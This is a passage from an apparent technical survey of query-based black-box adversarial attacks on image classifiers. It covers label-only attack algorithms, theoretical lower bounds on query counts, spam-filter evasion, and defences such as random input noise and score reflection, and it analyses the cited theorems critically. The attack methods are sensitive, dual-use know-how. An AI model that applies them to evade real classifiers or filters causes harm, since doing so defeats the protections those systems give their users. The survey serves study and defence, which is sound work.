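The measured gap between label-only and score-based attacks is wider than that. In tests by Ma and colleagues on ResNet-101, Sign-OPT's mean distance fell to 5 only after about 9,500 queries. The score-based bandit attack needed about 1,560 queries on average to succeed within the same radius on ResNet-50, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ and the bandit attack also used tiles. But most of the extra queries are probably needed because a label-only attacker starts far from x and has to turn the ray through a large angle, whereas a score-based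 attacker starts at x and stops at the first wrong label.

### Adding surrogate gradients

A surrogate model can supply a promising direction here too, but its ray distance is found by binary search, which gives no formula to differentiate. Ma and colleagues solve this with the implicit function theorem. The attacker finds the distance to the surrogate's boundary along θ, holds that distance fixed, and differentiates the surrogate's margin with respect to θ. The result is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's ray distance, and computing it takes no queries to the target.

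The simpler attack, Prior-Sign-OPT, adds this prior direction to the random ones and measures only the sign of the directional derivative along each, so every direction gets the same weight, however good the prior is. Even if the prior equalled the true gradient, the estimate's cosine similarity to that gradient would be only 1/√k.

Prior-OPT measures the prior more carefully. The attacker first combines the random directions into one vector using their signs, then measures two slopes by binary search, one along the prior and one along the combined vector. These slopes set the weights. If the prior's squared cosine with the gradient is D, the expected alignment is

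D + (1/(d − 1))·((2/π)(k − 2) + 1)·(1 − D)

where k counts the prior as one of the directions. This is the formula for the score-based attack PRGF, except that the random part carries the discount for signs.

On an image of 150,528 dimensions, with k = 50 and a prior whose cosine is 0.1, the expected alignment is 0.0102 for Prior-OPT, 0.0008 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.0002 for Sign-OPT. By this measure, Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT whenever the prior's cosine exceeds about 0.002. But Prior-OPT also needs two extra searches. If each search takes 14 queries and Sign-OPT uses 28 more queries for additional signs, the threshold rises to about 0.011.

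These results all concern a single gradient estimate, and Ma and colleagues prove nothing about how many queries a whole attack needs. In their untargeted tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, using one surrogate, ResNet-50, reduced the mean distance after 10,000 queries from 4.8 to 2.2 on ResNet-101. On Swin Transformer, which has a very different design, the same surrogate reduced it only from 9.9 to 9.6. Using five surrogates, four of them based at least partly on transformers, reduced it to 2.6.

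### Acceleration under an assumption of convexity

Xu and colleagues kept Sign-OPT's directions and changed the optimiser. Their attack, ARS-OPT, adapts accelerated random search to label feedback. With m for the vector of accumulated gradient estimates, each step works as follows:

1. Form a lookahead direction, a weighted average of θ and m.
2. Measure k signs there and combine them into one vector v of length 1.
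3. Measure the slope along v by binary search, and multiply v by it.
4. Use this estimate to take a step from the lookahead direction. The result is the new θ.
5. Divide the estimate by its expected alignment and use the longer vector to update m.

The division in the last step removes the estimate's bias, as the rescaling in PARS does. With 100 signs on an Inception-sized image, the division multiplies both the estimate's length and its random errors by about 4,200. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients and measures the slopes along them separately, as Prior-OPT does.

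The main theorem covers an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that ρ is smooth and convex. Let a be the expected alignment, M the smoothness constant and γ₀ a positive number that the attacker chooses. For ARS-OPT without surrogates, the theorem bounds the expected gap between ρ(θ) and its minimum ρ(θ*) after T steps by

(ρ(θ₀) − ρ(θ*) + (γ₀/2)‖θ₀ − θ*‖²) / (1 + aT√γ₀/(2√M))²

The bound falls as 1/T². For Sign-OPT, Xu and colleagues prove a slower rate of (ln T)/T.

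However, the ray distance cannot be convex on the whole space unless it is constant. It depends only on direction, so ρ(cθ) = ρ(θ) for every c > 0. Suppose ρ is convex and finite, and take any two vectors θ and ψ. For every weight w between 0 and 1,

θ + ψ = w·(θ/w) + (1 − w)·(ψ/(1 − w))

so convexity gives ρ(θ + ψ) ≤ wρ(θ) + (1 − w)ρ(ψ). As w shrinks to zero, this becomes ρ(θ + ψ) ≤ ρ(ψ). Any vector can be written as ψ plus something else, so no direction has a greater ray distance than ψ. But ψ was arbitrary, so all directions have the same ray distance. (If some rays never reach the boundary, a similar argument makes ρ constant inside the region where it is finite.)

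Even a flat boundary violates the convexity assumption. In the earlier example with b = 2, the ray distance is 6.3 at (10, 30) and 2 at (1, 0). If the ray distance were convex, it would be at most 4.2 at their midpoint, (5.5, 15), but it is 5.8.

The assumption can hold if the search is restricted to directions θ = n + z, with z perpendicular to the normal n of a flat boundary. The ray distance is then b√(1 + ‖z‖²), which is smooth and convex. The theorem therefore describes an idealised local problem of this kind, whereas the attack searches over all directions.

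The bound also guarantees little progress at realistic query counts. Taking 100 steps with 100 signs each on an Inception-sized image uses 10,000 queries before any binary searches. For a smooth function, the starting gap is at most M‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/2, so for any choice of γ₀, the theorem cannot guarantee that these steps shrink the gap by more than about 0.014%.

The attacks do much better than this in practice. The table gives the mean l2 distances that Xu and colleagues measured on 1,000 ImageNet images, where lower is better. QEBA runs HopSkipJump in a reduced space, such as one of coarse patterns, and the last row shows ARS-OPT in a space of 9,408 dimensions.

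| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 18.1 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| PARS-OPT, one surrogate | 14.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
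| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| ARS-OPT, reduced space | 25.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 |

Acceleration alone helped against Swin Transformer and in the targeted attack, but not in the untargeted attack on Inception-v4. Reducing the dimension helped more in all three cases, as it did for score-based attacks. In the targeted attack, Prior-OPT ended up performing worse than Sign-OPT, which the theory of single estimates does not predict. This is possibly because a ray that reaches the target class in the target model may miss it in the surrogate, in which case Ma and colleagues compute the prior for a different class.

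### Searching the corners with labels

Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu introduced RayS for l-infinity attacks in 2020. Like SignHunter, it searches only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, but it uses only the predicted label. The attacker starts with +1 everywhere and flips ever smaller blocks, as in SignHunter, but keeps a flip if the ray distance falls. ADBA, a later variant, saves queries by testing two candidate flips at the same distance and then reducing that distance until only one still changes the label.

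This restriction to corners works very well for untargeted attacks. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on ImageNet with an l-infinity limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries. RayS succeeded on 93.4% of images, HopSkipJump on 19.2% and Sign-OPT on 7.8%.

Liu and colleagues set out to explain this success by proving that RayS approximates the fast gradient sign method. Their first theorem concerns m independent random sign vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of them has a cosine of at least ζ with the gradient, provided that

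m ≥ ln(1/δ)·e^(Cdζ²)

for some constant C of at least 1. This number is exponential in d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, a cosine of 0.1, a probability of one half and C = 1, it comes to about 15 trillion. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which is only about 195, evidently in place of 1.5 × 10¹³.) If the gradient is spread evenly over the coordinates, a normal approximation suggests that about 50 million would be enough.

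Sign-OPT's formula gives an alignment of 0.01, which corresponds to the same cosine, after only 48 signs, because Sign-OPT combines its answers while the theorem relies on one lucky guess. RayS does not guess whole vectors either. If the boundary were flat, flipping coordinates one at a time would find every sign in one pass of 3,072 flips, so the theorem greatly understates what RayS can do.

The second theorem covers the block search itself. It assumes that no gradient entry exceeds G in magnitude, and bounds the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones from below by

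(‖∇L‖₁/G)·(1 − ϖ)

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries and ϖ is the total relative error from choosing the wrong blocks. Even with no such errors, the guarantee is modest. If the entries of an Inception-sized gradient were roughly normal, it would promise only about 59% correct signs.

The theorem also does not bound ϖ in terms of queries, and ϖ may be large. The definition of ϖ ranks blocks by the sum of their absolute derivatives, but flipping a block changes the loss by a signed sum. If half the derivatives in a block point one way and half the other, the block ranks highly although flipping it changes the loss little. Liu and colleagues call this effect gain cancellation and designed their attack, DPAttack, to reduce it.

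DPAttack starts from a patterned direction instead of +1 everywhere. Without using any queries, the attacker splits the image into small blocks, measures how much each spatial frequency varies between blocks, draws random noise with the same variances, and keeps only its signs. The attacker then treats each run of equal signs as a unit in the search, which reduces about 150,000 coordinates to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs. On ResNet-50, the patterned direction reached the boundary at an average l-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.315 for uniform noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting direction.

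A third theorem is meant to explain this advantage. It shows that if the noise is positively correlated with a surrogate for the gradient, the starting direction has a positive expected inner product with the gradient's signs. But an attacker who draws the noise without knowing the gradient is as likely to draw a given pattern as its negative, so the true expectation is zero. A better explanation is that more of the noise's energy is at frequencies to which the network is sensitive, which raises the squared cosine without favouring either sign.

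### Finding a target class

Searching only corners has a weakness in targeted attacks. If the starting ray never reaches the target class, its ray distance is infinite, and flipping a block gives no information unless the new ray happens to reach that class. HopSkipJump avoids this problem by starting at a real image of the target class. A corner search cannot rely on the same start, because it would keep only the signs of the difference between that image and x, and the ray in that direction usually misses the target class.

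Yuan and colleagues measured how often such a sign direction reaches the target class at at least one of 200 distances. Directions from images of the target class reached it 38.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet. With images of other classes, the rates were 21.5% and 0.5%.

GuidedRay, an attack by Yuan and colleagues, generates many varied directions from one or more images of the target class. The attacker rotates or crops an image, changes its colours or adds noise, then takes the signs of the difference between the altered image and x. The attacker tests each direction with one query, at the same l2 distance from x as the altered image. If a direction passes the test, the attacker measures its ray distance and continues with RayS. Yuan and colleagues support the design with experiments but prove no theorem about it.

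On ImageNet with 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images, HopSkipJump on 35.5% and RayS on none. With 30 images of the target class instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate rose to 77.4%. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, much more than the untargeted attacks were allowed. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03, GuidedRay reached 81.0% and the best competing attack 69.5%. GuidedRay also did best against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but its success rate was only 5.7%.

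Finding a direction seems to be the main obstacle on ImageNet. With one image of the target class and up to 10,000 tests, GuidedRay found a usable direction for 42.0% of images, only slightly above its final success rate. Yuan and colleagues report that 47.2% of directions from unaltered target images passed the one-query test on ImageNet, but only 10.1% of such directions reached the target class in the scan of 200 distances. This gap is hard to explain, because a direction that passes at one distance should nearly always pass the scan too. The scan clipped pixel values to the valid range, but the test may have accepted points outside it.

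## Lower bounds on the number of queries

The query counts so far come from particular attacks, so each is an upper bound on the number an attacker needs. A lower bound of N queries means that, for any possible method using fewer than N, some member of a given class of functions or classifiers makes the method fail. Different methods may fail on different members, and a method can still succeed with fewer queries on most of the class.

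Counting the possible answers gives a simple lower bound. Suppose a point is hidden in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and each query returns yes or no. T queries produce at most 2^T sequences of answers, so a deterministic method can end at no more than 2^T different points. A ball of radius 1/2 has (1/2)^d times the volume of the original ball, so the method needs at least 2^d end points to come within 1/2 of every possible hidden point. It therefore needs at least d queries. A lucky guess may find a particular point sooner, but no method can guarantee success with fewer than d queries.

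Most results below give only the order of a bound. "Order d" means some fixed multiple of d, and the multiple may be large or small.

### Noisy values of convex functions

Theorists first proved lower bounds on the number of queries for convex functions whose values a method can observe only with random noise. Let τ be the permitted error, the most by which the function's value at the returned point may exceed its minimum.

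*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at or above a fixed rate in every direction. It proves that no method can guarantee an error below order √(d/T) after T noisy function values. For functions that are also smooth, it gives an algorithm with an error of order d·√(d/T), up to logarithmic factors, which is a factor of d above the lower bound. The algorithm achieves the same rate when each query reveals only which of two points has the lower value, and the answer is sometimes wrong. Sign-OPT also makes comparisons of this kind, but the ray distance it compares is not convex.

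Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that the best achievable error for smooth, strongly convex functions after T queries is exactly of order √(d²/T). Reaching an error of τ therefore takes on the order of d²/τ² queries, whereas a method that receives noisy gradients needs only on the order of 1/τ. For d = 268,203, as for Inception v3, and τ = 0.1, these are about 7 trillion and 10 queries, ignoring constants.

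The factor d² depends on each query having its own noise, because finite differences over short distances then magnify the noise too much to be useful. The noise largely cancels if both values in a difference share it, for example when the randomness comes from a sample of data and the method can evaluate two points on the same sample. For this case, John Duchi, Michael Jordan, Martin Wainwright and Andre Wibisono proved in 2015 that order d/τ² queries are necessary and, up to logarithmic factors, sufficient for convex functions with bounded slopes. Noisy gradients would require order 1/τ² queries, so having only values multiplies the number of queries by d. With one value per noise sample, Shamir's lower bound of d²/τ² extends to these broader convex classes.

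The bounds can vary greatly with the class of functions. For quadratic functions, Shamir found a method whose error falls as 1/T, although Jamieson and colleagues had used quadratic functions to prove that the error can fall no faster than 1/√T. An example in one dimension shows how both can be true. Suppose the function is either (x − w)²/2 or (x + w)²/2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the wrong minimum gives an error of 2w². At a point x, the two functions differ by 2|x|w, so telling them apart there takes about 1/(2xw)² queries.

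If the method may query only within a distance w of zero, it needs at least 1/(4w⁴) queries, and the smallest achievable error is of order 1/√T. If it may query at x = 1, it needs only 1/(4w²), and the error is of order 1/T. The hard example of Jamieson and colleagues uses a search region that shrinks as T grows, while Shamir keeps the region fixed. Querying far from the minimum helps only because a quadratic has the same shape everywhere, whereas two general convex functions can be identical except near their minima.

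### Exact values

An undefended classifier usually returns the same scores for the same input, so bounds that rely on noise do not apply to it. Lower bounds are harder to prove without noise, since a single exact number can in principle carry unlimited information. For convex functions with bounded slopes on a ball of radius 1, the best earlier bound for randomised methods was of order min(d, 1/τ²), no higher than the bound for methods that receive gradients.

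Zhang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, reports a proof of the missing factor d, which makes the bound d·min(d, 1/τ²) and matches known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) reports a bound close to d² for deterministic methods. Both are preprints from July 2026. If they are correct, the extra factor d comes from observing function values instead of gradients, even when the values are exact.

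### Nonconvex functions

A network's loss is not convex, and finding the global minimum of a general nonconvex function is intractable. Theorists therefore study the easier goal of finding a near-stationary point, where the gradient has length at most τ. Let f be M-smooth, and let V be its starting value minus its lowest value.

The upper bound follows from the smoothness inequality used to analyse PRGF. While the gradient norm exceeds τ, an ideal gradient step lowers f by at least τ²/(2M). The total decrease cannot exceed V, so the method takes at most 2MV/τ² steps. Estimating each gradient one coordinate at a time takes d + 1 queries, so the total is of order dMV/τ² queries.

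Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, prove a lower bound in which the dimension d and the accuracy term MV/τ² multiply. Separate lower bounds of d and MV/τ² would imply only the larger of the two, so they would not rule out a method that learns useful directions once, using about d queries, and then reuses them at every step. The hard function in the proof has on the order of MV/τ² stages, each with a new hidden direction chosen at random. Its values contain no information about the next stage until the method queries a point close to the place that the current direction marks, and the gradient becomes small only after the last stage.

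If queries return exact values, each one gives at most one linear measurement of the current hidden direction. To pass a stage, the method must produce a guess whose cosine with that direction exceeds 15/16. This takes order d queries per stage, by the same k/d calculation that limits a single gradient estimate. Multiplying by the number of stages gives a lower bound of order dMV/τ², which matches the upper bound.

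For noisy function values, Xia and Yuan prove a lower bound of order d/τ⁴, up to other constants. The bound holds even if a method can evaluate the same noise sample at many points. Saeed Ghadimi and Guanghui Lan had already published a method that achieves this rate.

Both bounds have conditions. The dimension must be large compared with the number of stages, and the linear dependence on V is proved only up to a limit set by how steep the function may be. Further constructions in the same preprint raise that limit, but the best dependence on V is still open.

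The constants also matter for attacks, and the proof for exact values gives no lower bound on the number of queries for an ordinary ImageNet attack. Its bound on a method's chance of success includes an error term that shrinks as the dimension grows. With a single stage and a budget of 10,000 queries, this term falls below 1 only when the input has more than about 1.3 million dimensions, nearly five times as many as Inception v3's input. Xia and Yuan were interested in how the number of queries grows and did not try to make the constants small.

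Narrower classes of functions can require fewer queries. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) considers functions whose second derivatives also change slowly. The best earlier method for such functions needed order d/τ^(7/4) queries, up to logarithms. The new method replaces d in that term with an effective dimension, which is small if the function curves strongly in only a few directions, and adds a term of order d/τ^(3/2).

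An attack must also keep the image inside a ball. In *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that when a method may query only inside an l2 ball and the values are noisy, the lower bound on the number of queries is still a dimension factor multiplied by an accuracy factor. They state that an automated research system did nearly all of the work, that they reviewed it afterwards, and that they do not plan to submit it to a journal.

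Constraints also affect which estimator works best. At an unconstrained minimum the gradient is zero, so the variance of a random-direction estimate shrinks to zero as the method converges. At a minimum on the boundary of the permitted region, the gradient and the variance both stay nonzero. *Query-Efficient Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses randomly chosen blocks of coordinates instead of random directions. Its best method needs order d/τ⁴ queries when the constraints are themselves black boxes. An l-infinity attacker has an easier problem because the constraint is a known box. For such constraints, the paper cites coordinate methods whose query counts grow only as 1/τ².

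### Why an attack can be easier

Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) note in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* that a near-stationary point of a general smooth function need not be optimal in any sense. It need not be an adversarial example either. In a two-class network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999, that factor is 0.0001, so the original image may already be near-stationary even though the network classifies it correctly.

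An attack could also succeed where no near-stationary point exists. If the loss is linear, its gradient has the same length everywhere, so no number of queries can find such a point, but an attacker could still reach the edge of the ball and change the label.

The hard functions of Zhang and colleagues are similar to this case. Their value falls steadily along one coordinate, which is given to the method in advance, and the hidden directions produce only small bumps. A method that only had to reach a low value could move along the known coordinate to the edge of the ball without learning any hidden direction. Almost all the queries go into finding the one small region where the slope vanishes, which an attacker has no reason to reach.

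A bound based on how much the loss must change fits attacks better. Suppose the loss is linear across an l2 ball and the attacker knows nothing about the gradient's direction. By the k/d limit, k queries then achieve on average at most √(k/d) of the white-box rise in the loss. If the label changes at a fraction c of that rise, the attack needs about c²d queries. On Inception v3, c = 0.01 gives about 27 queries. A fragile classifier can therefore be attacked with few queries in any dimension. This bound can also fail if the attacker knows something about the gradient or the loss is not linear.

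### Evading a classifier at the lowest cost

Computer security researchers studied query complexity before anyone attacked deep networks. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek considered a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter while minimising a weighted sum of the changes to its features. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can test others, learning only whether the filter blocks them. Lowd and Meek called a class of filters learnable if the spammer can find an accepted message that nearly minimises this sum, using a number of queries that grows at most polynomially with the number of features.

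If a linear filter has continuous features, a spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as they like with a polynomial number of queries. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature that moves the filter's score most per unit of cost, so the spammer can search along each feature separately and compare the results. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word occurs, and all cost the same to change, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds an evasion within a factor of two of the minimum cost.

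In 2012, Blaine Nelson and colleagues extended this to classifiers for which one of the two classes is a convex region. Suppose the blocked class is convex and distance from the original message is measured in l1, the sum of the absolute changes to the features. To test whether an evasion exists within distance c, the attacker queries the 2d points that change one of the d features up or down by c. These are the corners of the l1 ball of radius c around the original message. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity implies that it blocks the whole ball, so any evasion must be farther away than c. If it accepts a corner, that corner is an evasion at distance c. Repeating the test in a binary search over c finds a near-minimal evasion without mapping the boundary.

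This test relies on the l1 ball having only 2d corners. For l2 distance, Nelson and colleagues proved that the number of queries can grow exponentially with d. Suppose the filter blocks every query within distance 2b of the original message and accepts the rest. The blocked class could then be the whole ball of radius 2b, or that ball minus a slice that comes within b of the centre. To be sure of coming within a factor of two of the minimum distance, an attacker must rule out every such slice.

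A blocked query rules out only slices facing within 60 degrees of the query's direction. In high dimensions, those directions cover a tiny part of the sphere. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, covering the whole sphere takes more than 10^191 queries.

Practical label-only attacks do not need exponentially many queries because they never prove that no closer adversarial example exists. The exponential bound would apply to them only if the classifier's adversarial examples lay in a few narrow directions and the attacker had to find the nearest one.

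### Perfect adversaries and robust learning

In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) consider someone who has bought a classifier and wants to check its robustness with label queries. The buyer knows a class of functions that contains the classifier, and knows which changes to each input are allowed.

Certification can be impossible with any fixed number of label queries, even for a simple class of classifiers. Suppose a straight line separates two labels in the plane, and the allowed changes form a disc. The line may cut off an arbitrarily thin slice of the disc or narrowly miss it, and no fixed number of queries can always distinguish the two cases. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore also define a tolerant form of certification, which is possible for more classes of classifiers.

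A perfect adversary finds an adversarial example for every input that has one. If it finishes without finding any for a given input, the labels it has seen prove that none exists. Someone training a robust classifier can therefore use this finite list of labelled points in place of the infinitely many points in the ball around the input.

Ashtiani and colleagues show that if a perfect adversary can succeed with few queries, a learner can train a robust classifier from relatively few examples. The result requires the class of classifiers to be properly compressible, meaning roughly that a small part of the training set is enough to reconstruct a suitable classifier. It follows that if robust learning in such a class takes very many examples, every perfect adversary needs many queries. This lower bound does not rule out an adversary that uses few queries but misses a few cases.

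### Reaching half of the white-box success

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) allows the attacker to fail on some of the inputs that have adversarial examples. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some change of l2 length at most ε leads to a misclassification, which is the best success rate a white-box attacker could reach. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker with q label queries reaches at least half of that rate, for at least 99% of the possible training sets.

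The attacker in this definition knows the distribution of the data, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm, and it has unlimited computing power. It does not know the training set or any random choices made during training. If it knew both, it could often reconstruct the classifier and would need no queries.

Głuch and Urbanke's attacker is weaker than a real one in one respect, because it cannot query again when a new input arrives. After its last query, it must commit to a single rule that assigns a perturbation to every possible input. They model this restriction on attacks that use queries to train a surrogate and then transfer adversarial examples from it.

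Their general bound is a counting argument like the one about the hidden point. Let s be the highest probability with which a rule fixed in advance reaches half of the white-box success against a newly trained classifier. An attacker with q yes-or-no answers can end with at most 2^q different rules, so its chance of success is at most 2^q·s. If it may fail with probability at most κ, then

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

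Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary. The less predictable the boundary is before training, the smaller s becomes. Because the bound is logarithmic in s, a large bound requires a very small s. If a fixed rule works against only one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the bound is just 20 queries. A bound of 10,000 queries requires s to be about 2^(−10,000).

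Nearest-neighbour classification can produce probabilities this small. The classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Głuch and Urbanke analyse an example in which the data lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each class. The segments have length m and are a distance z apart. With 2m training points, each segment has about one per unit of length. An input on a segment gets the wrong label only if no training point of its own class lies within a distance z of it.

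Such gaps occur at random, and nearly independently in distant parts of the segment. A rule fixed in advance would have to be right in each of order m nearly independent places, so its chance of success falls exponentially with m. The logarithm then gives a lower bound of order m queries. The theorem applies to perturbations of length z/10 and an attacker that must reach a share 1 − λ of the white-box success, where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on z. This may be stricter than requiring one half.

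The bound applies to attacking the whole distribution. An attacker targeting one input only has to explore a small disc around it, and the number of queries needed for this need not grow with m. Practical query counts are per image, so attacking 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each takes a million queries in total. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that how many queries it takes to attack a single point is a separate and equally valid question.

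Głuch and Urbanke's second example uses data on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, one for each class. The classifier is a quadratic network, which squares its hidden units, so its boundary can be an ellipsoid. They argue that an attacker needs order d queries. They also suggest that linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks may be much less secure than nearest-neighbour methods, whose decisions in one region depend little on those elsewhere.

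### The definitions compared

In the table, τ is the permitted error or gradient length, and the bounds leave out constant factors. "Label" means a yes-or-no answer about the predicted class. The row for Lowd and Meek and the l1 row for Nelson and colleagues give upper bounds.

| Result | What the method or attacker knows | What a query returns | What counts as success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
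| Shamir | function is smooth and strongly convex | one value with fresh noise | value within τ of the minimum | d²/τ² |
| Duchi and colleagues | function is convex with bounded slopes | values at two points with shared noise | value within τ of the minimum | d/τ² |
| Zhang | function is convex with bounded slopes | exact value | value within τ of the minimum | d·min(d, 1/τ²), up to logarithms |
| Xia and Yuan | function is smooth, possibly nonconvex | exact value | gradient no longer than τ | dMV/τ² |
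| Lowd and Meek | classifier is linear; one accepted example | label | near-minimal weighted cost | polynomial in d is enough |
| Nelson and colleagues, l1 | blocked class is convex | label | near-minimal l1 cost | polynomial in d is enough |
| Nelson and colleagues, l2 | blocked class is convex | label | near-minimal l2 cost | exponential in d |
| Ashtiani and colleagues | class of possible classifiers | label | an adversarial example wherever one exists | few only if robust learning takes few examples |
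| Głuch and Urbanke, nearest neighbour | data distribution and learning algorithm | label | share 1 − λ of white-box success, with one rule for all inputs | m |
| Głuch and Urbanke, quadratic network | data distribution and learning algorithm | label | half of white-box success, with one rule for all inputs | d |

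## When the model's answers break the assumptions

Every bound and attack so far depends on what a query returns, which the defender controls. Most of them assume that the same image always gets the same answer, that the reported scores follow the true loss, that the service evaluates each query separately, and that all queries count equally toward the attacker's query budget. Defenders can break the first three assumptions, and the fourth often fails without any deliberate defence.

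### Answers that vary at random

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, pointed out that query-based attacks implicitly assume that each output corresponds exactly to the submitted input. They proposed breaking this link by adding a little noise to every input. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a defence of the same kind. When a user submits x, the model classifies x + νv instead, where v is a fresh vector of standard normal entries and ν sets the size of the noise. An attacker who measures a forward difference along u with probe size h then gets

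(f(x + hu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)) / h

If the loss is linear, the numerator is h⟨g, u⟩ + ν⟨g, v₁ − v₂⟩. The first term is the signal, typically of size h‖g‖, and the second is noise, typically of size √2·ν‖g‖, so the noise-to-signal ratio depends only on ν/h. With h = 0.001, as in the NES attack, and ν = 0.02, the noise is 28 times as large as the signal. For small k, the alignment of an NES estimate falls by a factor of 1 + 2(ν/h)², so the attacker needs about 800 times as many directions to reach the same alignment.

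Qin and colleagues prove a convergence bound for nonconvex losses whose slope has a known limit. After T steps, the average squared length of the smoothed loss's gradient is at most a constant times

(ν/h + √2/2) / √T

The number of steps needed to bring this bound below a given level grows with the square of the bracketed term. For ν/h = 20, that is about 860 times as many steps as without noise, close to the result of the linear calculation.

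However, this is an upper bound on the number of steps, and a defender needs a lower bound, as *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) points out. The linear calculation is better evidence that noise slows an attack, but it covers only one estimator.

For attacks based on random search, Qin and colleagues show that noise reverses the decision to keep or reject a change with probability at most 2Gν√d/|Δ|, where G is the steepest slope of the loss and Δ is the true change in loss. This bound can exceed 1, in which case it gives no information about the probability. For example, when the Square Attack replaces its largest square on Inception v3, the image moves by at most about 11.6 in l2 distance, so |Δ| is at most 11.6·G. With ν = 0.02, the bound is then at least 1.8.

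An attacker who knows about the noise can use larger probes. Going from h = 0.001 to h = 0.01 reduces the factor of 801 to 9 without extra queries. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, NES almost never failed when h and ν were both 0.01. But larger probes also increase the error from curvature, and the best finite-difference step balances this error against the noise. On ImageNet, raising h from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for the bandit attack.

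The attacker can also repeat each query n times and average the answers. As n grows, the average converges to a smoothed loss, which is deterministic and no steeper than the original, so the noise-free analysis applies to it. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect because one noise term in their bound for this case does not vanish as n grows, but the term remains only because the bound is loose. Averaging is limited by the number of queries it needs. On a linear loss, n repeats along one direction never give a better gradient estimate than n fresh directions.

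Averaging should therefore mainly help attacks that base each decision on a single comparison. With ν = 0.02 and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging ten repeats cut the Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1% but raised that of NES from 76.2% to 78.1%. The bandit attack's failure rate also fell, from 60.4% to 49.0%, which the linear calculation does not predict.

Noise also makes the model less accurate for ordinary users. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on unaltered ImageNet images and the failure rates of three l-infinity attacks. Qin and colleagues tuned the probe size and the number of repeats for each attack, so the failure rates are for attackers who know about the defence.

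| Defence | Accuracy | NES fails | Bandit attack fails | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Noise, ν = 0.05, after training on noisy images | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

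Noise alone stopped half of the bandit attacks but only a tenth of the Square Attacks, and it lowered accuracy by about two points. Noise and adversarial training worked much better together than separately, but the combination lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points.

Random noise also disturbs label-only attacks, which use the model's label to determine which side of the boundary a nearby point is on. Suppose the boundary is flat and the attacker probes from a point on it, as in HopSkipJump. If ν equals h, the label gives the probe's correct side 75% of the time. If ν is 20 times h, it does so only 51.6% of the time. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds the noise to the model's intermediate features instead of its input, and analyses both score-based and label-only attacks.

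### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, leave the input unchanged and alter the scores after the model has computed them. Their defence, AAA, acts on the margin m, the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score. It divides the range of margins into intervals of length 6 and, in its linear version, reflects each interval about its midpoint a:

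reported margin = a − (m − a)

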